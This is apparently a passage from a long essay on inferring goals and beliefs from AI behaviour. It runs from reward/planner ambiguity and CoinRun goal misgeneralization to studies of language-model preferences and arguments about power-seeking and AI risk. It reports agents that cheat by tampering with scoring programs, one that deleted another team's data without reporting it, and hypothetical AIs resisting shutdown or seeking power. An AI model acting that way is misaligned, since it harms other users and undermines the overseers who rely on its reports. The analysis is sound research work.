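| To avoid cheese | Takes the worst move |
| Nothing | Runs to the cheese whatever it wants |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | Takes the best move |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and output the policy. They also assume that the observer already knows what the system would do in every situation, so watching it for longer can't narrow down the reward function.

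Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to choose between the explanations. Running any sensible explanation of the mouse produces its policy, and a short extra program can turn that policy into either of the last two explanations in the table, so those two are always close in length to the shortest possible explanation. Turning the cheese-loving explanation into the cheese-avoiding one takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. The result may be a few bits longer or shorter, depending on the language. A ten-bit difference would make one of them about a thousand times as probable as the other, but the mouse's behaviour wouldn't determine which.

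The result holds for "reasonable" languages, in which these operations are short. The correct explanation would be the simplest in a language that abbreviated it to a single symbol, but someone would have to know that explanation already to design the language. A penalty on computing time does not help either, because a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations of human behaviour are much longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible explanation has to specify people's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what they will pay, and why it seems to affect chocolate more than wine. For the mouse, "it wants cheese and takes the best move" is about as short as anything else in the table. So a preference for simplicity may allow a sensible explanation for simple systems but rule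 it out for complicated ones, which people most want to understand.

MEG also fails to distinguish a goal from its negation. Its signed version does distinguish them, but only by assuming that systems do better than chance at achieving their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they don't follow from observations alone. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

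Someone who only wants to predict the mouse as it is now can use any row of the table, but the rows give different predictions for what happens when somebody improves its planning. A mouse that wants cheese will keep running towards it, while a mouse that wants to avoid cheese, and has been choosing badly, will start running away.

Information about how the system reaches its decisions might help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, and Bob is betting as though his is even stronger. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, because of his confidence, that she will. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, provided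 that the labels in it meant what they seemed to mean.

Beliefs can be as hard to attribute as goals. A chatbot may assert one thing and then contradict it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that if the model takes no actions, it isn't obvious which statement to count as its belief.

#### Which attributions are permissible

McGregor and colleagues consider an observer who may choose which beliefs to attribute to a system as well as which goal. The observer attributes to the system the belief that it is in some imagined environment, and the goal of bringing about an event there that counts as success. The attribution is *permissible* if no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, and in general there are many.

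Any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal behaviour under some attribution, as with the circling triangle, but McGregor and colleagues prove that random behaviour never is. A policy that tosses a coin between two plans has a chance of success halfway between theirs, so one of the plans must do at least as well as the coin toss.

The verdict changes when the observer assumes that the system has limits. Suppose a driver must take the second exit but can't remember whether the first has gone by. The driver will take the first exit if they always turn off, and miss both if they never do. A driver who turns off with probability q at each exit succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which peaks at one quarter when q is one half. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver with no memory. An observer who didn't know about the driver's memory would attribute the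 same behavior to noise.

McGregor and colleagues also show that beliefs attributed at one moment can stay permissible as the system learns, but the right way to update them depends on the goal. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first move and landing in room X, where button A brings another success. Otherwise it lands in room Y, where only button B brings success. It can't tell the rooms apart. If it wants to succeed at least once, it should press B, because in room X it has already succeeded. An observer who assumed it wanted as many successes as possible would wrongly conclude from this choice that it believed it was probably in room Y.

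### Making verdicts comparable

Disagreements about priors are the easiest to handle. If researchers publish the evidence in nats as well as the final probability, readers can apply their own priors. For example, 6.85 nats of evidence for "agent" gives a probability of 99.9 per cent to a reader who began with even odds, and sceptics and enthusiasts can use the same 6.85 nats to calculate their own probabilities.

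Researchers could fix the classes of device and agent models before they see the behaviour, and give both classes comparable flexibility. If agent models can change their goals, device models should be able to change their rules. Otherwise, a researcher could keep adding agent models until one fits, and so classify almost anything as an agent. A fixed list may still omit the right description, but everyone who uses it will be answering the same question.

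Reporting results for several classes would show which verdicts depend on the observer's assumptions. The verdict for the magenta run is still "agent" when the observer allows goals to switch. On the path where the triangle changed its target, that assumption alone decides the verdict, so reporting only the 34.2 nats would be badly misleading. Reporting results for several sets of variables would help in the same way. For the booking agent, giving both the zero for destinations and the 0.69 for destinations and requests describes it better than either number alone.

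Scoring a goal on unseen data guards against overfitting. Bayesian mixtures already do this to some extent, because they predict each move before learning from it, but a search for the best-fitting utility function does not. Suppose a robot moves at random, once from each of ten squares, and a search finds a goal that gives each of those moves a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other three directions. The goal beats chance by 12.8 nats on the moves it was fitted to, but would do worse than chance by 11.9 nats on average on ten new moves from the same squares.

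That check works because the robot moves at random. If it always made the same move from the same square, its moves on the old grid would keep fitting a contrived goal, so the observer would have to test it on a new grid.

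## Whether goals that fit past behaviour predict new behaviour

A new grid is easy to build, but arguments about AI catastrophe concern situations that nobody has observed or could safely stage. Rohin Shah, commenting on jbkjr's essay on Dennett, doubted that the intentional stance is much help in such situations.

People who argue that AI poses a risk typically predict that a system will do something new and disastrous once deployed, because it will be pursuing the wrong goal. On Dennett's view, this explanation means only that treating the system as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour. But all the evidence of this reliability comes from situations that humanity survived. Shah asked why anyone should expect this way of predicting behaviour to keep working in a situation where it predicts human extinction. Shah wrote that someone who accepts Dennett's account of agency should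 think "I guess AI risk wasn't actually about agency".

The argument for AI risk would then need other support. Shah suggested that this could come from knowledge of how the system works inside, trends in experimental results, and the *inductive biases* of the training method, which are its tendencies to find some solutions rather than others when many fit the training data.

jbkjr replied that the stance isn't limited to explaining what has already happened. An observer can require a goal attribution to predict new situations too, and drop it if it doesn't. To find one that does, the observer will want it to mirror the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, and that takes further assumptions about the system's design and training. jbkjr thought these assumptions explain why an attribution carries over to new cases, but don't replace the stance as an account of what people mean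 by "agent". jbkjr also accepted that the stance alone can't make the case for AI risk. Shah agreed with all of this.

The same problem affects predictions from the design stance, as with Dennett's alarm clock full of liquid helium. Predictions about new cases are safe when whatever made the old predictions succeed is still present. Chris Leong, another reader of jbkjr's essay, mentioned a metal ball that seems to be an agent because a magnet controls it. Someone who didn't know about the magnet under the table could predict the ball very well by assuming that it wanted to get somewhere, but those predictions would fail as soon as the magnet was gone.

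### A coin that moves

An early experiment shows how two goals can fit the same past behaviour but predict different behaviour in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

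"It wants to get the coin" and "it wants to go right" predict the same moves on every one of these levels, so watching more of them can't support one goal over the other. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and watching all of them would still have given zero nats of evidence for either goal over the other.

When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Suppose that whenever the coin is off the direct route, each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to what it predicts and 0.1 to the alternative. Each time the agent runs past the coin, "go right" gains

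ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2 nats

over "get the coin". Three such levels multiply the odds by about 730, while the whole of training had left them unchanged.

The agent could still get past obstacles on the new levels, so it didn't fail for lack of skill. An observer who had attributed the goal of going right would have gone on predicting it well, though one could also call going right a habit, as with the robot that always moves east. The intentional stance itself still worked, since only one of the attributions failed, but the observer could not have known from the agent's earlier behaviour which one to choose.

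The results of the new levels are also easy to misread, because an agent can get the coin without looking for it. In *CoinRun*, the standard agent got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, but a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it 55.50 per cent of the time, because coins often lie on the way. The difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

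Di Langosco and colleagues instead measured how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agent missed visible coins less often than that, even when every coin in training had been at the far right. So the coin probably influenced its behaviour, and neither "get the coin" nor "go right" was exactly what it had learned.

The more often Di Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the more likely the agent was to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level, so a little variety can be enough. How the training coins were placed is the kind of further information that jbkjr had in mind. Someone who knew that the coins had never moved during training would have had good reason to doubt that the agent was pursuing the coin, however well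 it played.

The CoinRun agents were far simpler than current language models, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how often current models learn the wrong goal. But the language model in Arghal and colleagues' gridworld also appeared to pursue a single goal until the researchers changed its surroundings and it went out of its way for useless keys.

### Similar systems with very different scores

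MEG has this problem too, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. The score covers only the situations a system actually encounters, so two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

Suppose two robots follow the same rules in every room of a building. In the east wing they always take the single best step towards a charger, and in the west wing they move at random. The entrance hall has a door to each wing, with chargers equally far behind both. The robots differ only in which door they take. Over the next 100 moves, with four directions to choose from each time, the robot in the east wing scores

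100 × ln 4 ≈ 139 nats

for the goal of reaching a charger, and the robot in the west wing scores zero. Anyone who saw only these numbers would think they were quite different machines. Carrying one robot through to the other wing would correct the mistake.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those in Kenton and colleagues' work on finding agents might separate true goals from spurious ones. A true goal would keep predicting the system's behaviour when its surroundings changed, while a spurious one would fit only the original surroundings, perhaps because it happened to coincide with the true goal there. They left this to future work. One difficulty is choosing what to change. In CoinRun, for example, rearranging the monsters would not have shown whether the agent was trying to reach the coin or the right-hand wall, because the coin would still have been next to the wall.

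### How much past behaviour can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how well an observer could predict an AI's new behaviour from its past behaviour under favourable conditions. They assume that the AI acts on a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and always chooses the action that this model predicts will bring the most utility. They also assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that its world model is right about what each decision leads to in the environment the observer has watched. They claim only that the model tracks the AI's behaviour, not that anything inside the AI looks like it. The observer knows what counts as utility but can't see the world model.

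Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types. The types depend on hidden factors such as fitness, so neither the AI nor the observer can tell which type a patient is.

| Type | Blood pressure | Does A work? | Does B work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On target | No | Yes |
| 2 | Off target | No | Yes |
| 3 | Off target | Yes | No |
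| 4 | On target | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Off target | No | No |

Drug A works for 40 per cent of patients and drug B for 60 per cent, so an AI whose goal is to maximise recoveries will prescribe B. If the hospital then uses the AI for patients who also take another drug that brings their blood pressure to the target, will the AI still prescribe B?

The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already on target. B works for both types and A for only one, which puts B ahead by 20 per cent of all patients. The other three types make up 60 per cent of patients, and nobody has seen how either treatment works for them at the target blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that make identical predictions about the original environment but different ones about these patients.

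| World model | A works for | B works for | The AI prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possibility | 20% | 80% | B |
| Another possibility | 80% | 40% | A |

They then calculate every value that the AI's estimate of B's lead could take. At one extreme, the AI believes that A works for all the patients whose blood pressure changes and B for none of them. At the other, it believes the opposite. The estimate must therefore lie between

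0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

Before watching the AI, the observer knew only that B's overall lead was between −1 and 1. Past behaviour has narrowed that range, but it still includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If the second drug had affected only 10 per cent of patients, and B had the same lead among the rest, the range would have been 0.1 to 0.3, and the observer could have been sure that the AI would go on prescribing B. In this simple case, the AI is predictable when the known lead is larger than the share of patients for whom the situation is new.

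#### What more experiments add

Bellot and colleagues prove that the range narrows when the observer has watched the AI in several environments and the AI's world model is right about all of them. Suppose a hospital plans to bring every patient to a target blood pressure and put them all on a diet. If 40 per cent of patients are already at the target and half of those already follow the diet, only 20 per cent already meet both conditions. An experiment that puts everyone on the diet raises this to 40 per cent, provided that diet doesn't affect blood pressure. The unknown share falls from 80 per cent to 60 per cent, even though the hospital hasn't tried the full change on anyone.

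The observer also has to know what the change will be. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure will be different, but the observer doesn't know what, the range is again −1 to 1, and no record of past behaviour, however long, rules out any decision. This bears on Shah's worry, since people who fear a catastrophe usually can't describe the circumstances in detail beforehand.

The range also widens if the AI has learned a slightly different goal from the one the observer has in mind. In the medical example, suppose the AI pursues its own standard of health, and a patient who is healthy by the official measure is also healthy by the AI's standard at least 90 per cent of the time. The range is then −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, the range is −1 to 1 again.

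Observing an AI's behaviour can't usefully answer some questions about it, even when the observer knows its goal. For example, Bellot and colleagues show that any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing it is treating someone fairly, in the sense that the result would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different group.

These results limit what an observer can be certain of, but the observer can still judge what is probable. The calculation counts every world model that fits the data, however odd. An observer might give a very low prior to the possibility that A works for everyone whose blood pressure changes and B for no one. The observer could then be fairly confident that the AI will prescribe B without being able to prove it. Knowledge of what causes what can also narrow the range of possibilities. Bellot and colleagues show this for the case where the observer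 knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once a third variable is taken into account. That assumption is a mathematical counterpart of what jbkjr said an attribution needs.

However, real systems may not meet the conditions of the calculation. If the AI's world model can be slightly wrong about the original environment, the range in the example widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. An AI that doesn't always choose the best action is even harder to predict.

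### Predicting answers from one inferred belief

The bounds apply to the worst case, and an attribution may do much better in practice. Smolin and Wilder tested this for the beliefs of language models. They start from interpretationism but don't commit to it as a theory of what beliefs are.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In every case, the model doesn't know whether a particular statement is true or false.

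| What the model reads | What it doesn't know | Example of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's age, weight, medical history and so on | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to recommend screening |
| Part of a game of Werewolf, as one player saw it | Whether another player is secretly a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Materials from a social science experiment | Whether the average result was higher in condition A than in B | Which condition to prioritise in a follow-up |

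The patients came from a US health survey, and the games were ones that language models had played against each other.

For each case, the researchers gave the model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown thing was, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice of ranges. One asked for a plain decision. The other twelve asked for a decision under stated conditions, with four levels of strictness and three ways of putting each level. For example:

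- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent
- accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is 4 times as costly as an unnecessary test

Someone who wants the best average result should treat all of these alike. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth taking when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 20 per cent. The other thresholds were 5, 10 and 33.3 per cent. A model's probability estimate for a patient should therefore determine all twelve answers. If the estimate is 15 per cent, the model should answer yes at the 5 and 10 per cent thresholds and no at the other two, however the question is put.

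#### Why the link from belief to action has to be simple

Smolin and Wilder give each case one hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They infer it from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the rest. The method would mean little without a restriction on how the number leads to answers, because a single number can encode any list of answers. Suppose a model gives thirteen yes-or-no answers. An observer could write 1 for each yes and 0 for each no after a decimal point, and call the result, say 0.1011010011010, the model's degree of belief. Reading off the digits would recover every answer, even though the number only records the answers and doesn't represent a belief.

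Hiding some answers from the observer helps, since a mere record can't predict what isn't in it. But a flexible enough rule could still pass off a regular and senseless pattern as a belief. A model might always screen patients it rated at moderate risk and never those it rated at high risk. Smolin and Wilder exclude such patterns by requiring that

log-odds of yes = a + b × log-odds of the belief

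where b is positive and a and b can differ from prompt to prompt. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).) A stronger belief that the patient is ill must therefore always make screening more likely. They also tie the hidden number to the probability that the model states when asked, so that 0.15 means roughly "15 per cent".

They tested whether the simple version was too strict by allowing two hidden numbers per case, and then by allowing a curved relationship. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

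#### How well the belief predicted

The researchers tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They estimated the belief from the three probability answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the same in reverse. One measure was *concordance*, or how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse.

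In the test closest to Shah's question, the researchers estimated a and b from two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with two of the three domains, and then made both changes at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked nearly all cases correctly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than on familiar prompts.

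Weaker models were also less consistent in how confident they had to be before acting. They often required more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. This difference had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra. For the best models, asking for a probability alone gave the observer over 90 per cent of the predictive power, measured against chance, that all the other answers together provided.

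The concept of belief helps predict the model's behaviour here because the relationship between belief and action carried over from kidney disease to werewolves. A list of risk factors for kidney disease could also predict which patients a model would screen, but it would be no use for finding werewolves.

The new domains were less new than they sound, though, because the observer inferred what a model would believe about a particular werewolf from the model's other answers about the same player. Only the link from belief to action came from elsewhere. In the situations that worry Shah, the observer may have no such answers.

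Most of the prompts also tell the model what to aim for, by giving it a threshold, a set of payoffs or the relative severity of two mistakes, so the observer only has to infer what the model believes. Every decision is a single choice between two options. Smolin and Wilder say that testing tasks beyond such one-off decisions is an important next step. An agent that spends a day on a project has to choose its own subgoals, and predicting those choices takes more than one number.

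### Whether preferences carry over to other tasks

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

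Wang and colleagues point out that training doesn't obviously explain these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks. An observer who inferred a model's goals from its training alone might well have guessed wrong about tedium. But an observer can't tell from a model's consistent choices between tasks how hard it will work on a task once it has started.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect the quality of a model's work. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving certain numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. These functions predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back, which is excellent by the standards of most measures of goal-directedness.

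The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They were told that if their entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which they had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other language models judged the entries in pairs without being told which outcome each was written for. They chose the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

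The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal to try hard. The prize also had some effect, because offering to fund something harmful made the models' work worse than offering nothing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that a preference will motivate a model elsewhere. An observer who had the utility functions could predict the next choice of the same kind very well, but couldn't predict the quality of an essay.

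The result could also mean that the model's main goal was to do what the user asked. The prompt asked for a good essay whichever outcome was on offer, so a model with that goal would write equally well for either. It might also care which outcome it got, but less than it cared about following the request. The experiment would then show that the fitted utility function left out the goal that mattered most for this task.

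Preferences do seem to affect some other tasks. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models which leisure activities they preferred for people. In separate conversations, they asked the models to pick at random between two activities on a user's behalf. Models from OpenAI and Google, and some from Anthropic, more often picked the activities they said they preferred. An observer who knew only the stated preferences could have predicted the supposedly random picks better than chance.

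In another of their tests, the user asks for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the answer falls on one side of a threshold. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side would trigger the donation. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman had looked for this kind of effect and not found it.

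One possible explanation is that in these tasks the model's answer or action brought about the outcome directly, whereas in the writing competition better work would only have improved the chance of winning. The studies also used different models and outcomes, so this is only a guess. Betley and colleagues don't assume that in every context a model pursues the values they attribute to it.

#### From one game to another

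The closest counterpart to the tests of belief is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026). They had three models play games in which a player's own earnings can conflict with a partner's earnings and with the environment. In one game, paying into a fund costs the contributor money but benefits the pair. In another, players risk a loss if they don't contribute enough between them. In the third, players share a resource that collapses if they take too much.

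The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated how each model fell short of ideal play, for instance by looking only one round ahead or by repeating its last move. This reduces the risk of mistaking poor planning for selfishness, but they acknowledge that it may not separate the two correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about goals and planners gives reason to take that warning seriously.

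The researchers also gave the models 15 tests, ten established and five new, consisting of one-off choices about how to divide money or whether to pay for environmental benefits. On these tests, models with no special instructions gave roughly equal weight to their own and their partner's earnings, but in all three games the weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero. An observer who relied on the tests would have expected the models to earn less for themselves in the games than they did.

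Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another. For this comparison, the researchers instructed the models to follow 23 different combinations of priorities. They then used the preferences and habits estimated in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in a different one. These predictions were usually correct at least as often as those of an observer who knew the model's instructions and assumed it would follow them perfectly.

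Consistency across different games is better evidence of transfer than any number of consistent answers to one kind of question. But the models received the same instructions at the start of every game, so some of the consistency probably came from the prompt. The consistency also had limits. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.985 in the game about avoiding a loss, but only 0.423 in the game about a shared resource. Abels and colleagues used scripted partners and told the models in advance what rule each partner would follow. They haven't yet tested partners who adapt or whose rules the model has to work out.

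## Which claims about AI risk depend on how goals are defined

To check the claim that an AI coding agent cheats on one task in ten, an observer doesn't need to decide what the agent wants. The claim that a more capable version would resist being switched off assumes a goal that the agent would keep pursuing in situations nobody has tried. The claim that the agent behaves well only because it has noticed that someone is testing it implies that its real goal differs from the one its behaviour suggests.

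### How often agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports scores ranging from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

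Calculating the score doesn't require deciding whether the agent wanted to free up space at any cost or didn't understand that the other team needed the file. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also defines cheating by what a model does. A run counts as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules prohibit. The institute uses another language model to find such runs, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model may miss some.

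These rates depend on which scenarios and rules someone chooses. But those choices concern the task, not the agent's beliefs and desires, and a critic who would classify the cases differently can recount them from the records.

People refer to goals when they explain the rates of cheating. The usual name for this kind of cheating, "reward hacking", suggests that the agent seeks reward. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes AIs that "knowingly violate rules" in pursuit of reward, which attributes both a belief and a desire to them. It also points out that trainers reward an AI for what it does while knowing little about why it does it, and that many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A cheating rate therefore can't establish that an agent wants reward. An experimenter could investigate this by offering one shortcut that raises the score without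 finishing the task and another that finishes the task without raising the score.

### Why power might help with almost any goal

Claims that capable AIs will seek power depend on more than how often an AI behaves in a certain way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to ask whether AI will hate humanity, because a system that picks whatever actions improve its chances of completing a task might seek resources, continued operation and freedom of action without any hostility. This argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some means are useful for a very wide range of ends, and it assumes that the system is trying to complete something.

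In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) states the conditions the agent must meet. It faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. It has a utility function over those outcomes and always takes the path with the highest expected utility. It is also certain that its utilities will never change and that it will keep maximising them.

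The observer doesn't know the utility function, so Tarsney treats it as random, subject to three conditions. No outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, no assignment of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

Tarsney understands power as the range of outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if it offers everything the other does and something else. Tarsney proves that, in this case, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position that gives more power.

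Suppose a robot can enter a room with buttons A and B or a room with buttons A, B and C, and each button produces a different outcome. There is one chance in three that C is its favourite, in which case it has to enter the larger room. Otherwise both rooms contain its favourite and it tosses a coin. The probability that it enters the larger room is

1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3

The argument about survival works in the same way. An agent that is still running can usually get much the same result as being off by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Tarsney also considers a stricter kind of power, which expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. A random agent will almost certainly choose this kind of power, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

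The theorems help much less when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as most real choices do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half and leaves each of the others at one sixth. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two agents, where an outcome the agent likes counts as 1 and any other as 0.

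| Agent | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the outcome it dislikes, while one that is hard to please prefers to make its favourite outcome more likely. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals can't say which option it is more likely to choose. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power would predict the choices of random agents.

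Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. It might not be very informative about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from having such power and seeking power means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

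One agent's power also doesn't always reduce the power of others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that each would accept anything another suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. An AI's power threatens people when the AI wants something different from them and won't defer.

### Whether a predictive attribution is enough

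Suppose the coding agent gets a very high MEG score for repairing programs. The score covers only the situations the agent encountered, whereas Tarsney's results require an agent that would keep maximising the same utility function whatever choices it faced. To apply those results to the coding agent, the observer has to assume that the attribution carries over to new situations, an assumption Rohin Shah questioned.

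The observer's choice of variables matters here too. Suppose an outcome includes everything the agent did along the way, not just how the world ended up. "Someone switched it off" and "it stayed on and did nothing" are then different outcomes. The agent can no longer reach every outcome by staying on that it could reach by being switched off, so the simplest argument that it would try to survive fails. An agent might well care about such outcomes, for example if it wants to have obeyed its instructions.

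Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. That seems right, but developers aren't completely ignorant of an agent's preferences, since they choose how to train it and can watch what it does.

If an attribution is good enough to identify a particular goal, the observer may not need to rely on instrumental convergence and can ask directly whether an agent with that goal would have reason to seek power. An agent that only wants to get some tests to pass before five o'clock might have a use for more computing time, but it would have little use for control of a government.

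### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of the subject often run together:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

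Arguments for Goal Pursuit often assume that AIs are well described as optimising goals, which Thorstad says may not be obvious. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires an agent that cares so little about everything else that it would accept humanity's disempowerment. Thorstad, by contrast, wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

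A score for a single goal can't show this. The coding agent might have nearly the highest possible MEG for repairing programs and still stop as soon as a repair conflicted with an instruction, if no such conflict came up during measurement. Observers would need to know how it trades one goal off against another, including when the stakes are much higher than in any test.

The definition of misalignment matters for the same reason. Thorstad notes that if misalignment means having any goal that people would consider undesirable, an AI that values humans drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned. It would be unsurprising if developers released AIs that were misaligned in this sense, but that would not imply a catastrophe.

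Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that supports instrumental convergence by counting reward functions. In one of their examples, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Each room contains several states, while shutting down leads to one state that the agent can never leave. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among all the states make entering a room better than shutting down. Turner and colleagues take this as a reason to expect agents to tend to avoid shutdown.

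Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. The agent can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, if Dreamland is large enough, at least as many shuffles favour it as favour either room.

Suppose an agent heads for its favourite state. If there are nine states in the rooms and one shutdown state, ranking the states at random makes shutdown the favourite one time in ten. If the modeller divides shutdown into 91 states that differ only in which sheep the agent is counting, the agent will head for one of them 91 times in a hundred. Anyone who replies that the agent wouldn't care which sheep it was counting can no longer use the number of states to show what agents are likely to want, as the original argument did.

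Another of Thorstad's arguments is less convincing. In one experiment, a simple agent trained to open chests also learned to collect keys, and later collected keys while ignoring the chests. Thorstad thinks a language model is unlikely to do anything similar, because any current model can explain why that would be a mistake. But the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested went out of its way for keys that opened nothing, so what a model can explain isn't a reliable guide to what it does. Thorstad's stronger point is that no known case of this kind comes close to the degree of misalignment that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

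### Soares on wanting without desires

In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares argues that an AI can be dangerous even if its goals are only patterns in its behaviour. He is talking about wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which is the reliable steering past obstacles that he and Yudkowsky describe in their book's online resources. He expects AIs to develop these wants as they get better at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects. Nobody can plan for everything that might go wrong in such a project, so an AI that succeeds has to keep finding ways round new problems. He adds that the AI may want something other than what its developers trained it to achieve.

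A worrying extension of Dennett's view is that if an AI reliably overcomes every obstacle, it endangers people in its way, whether or not it has any inner desires.

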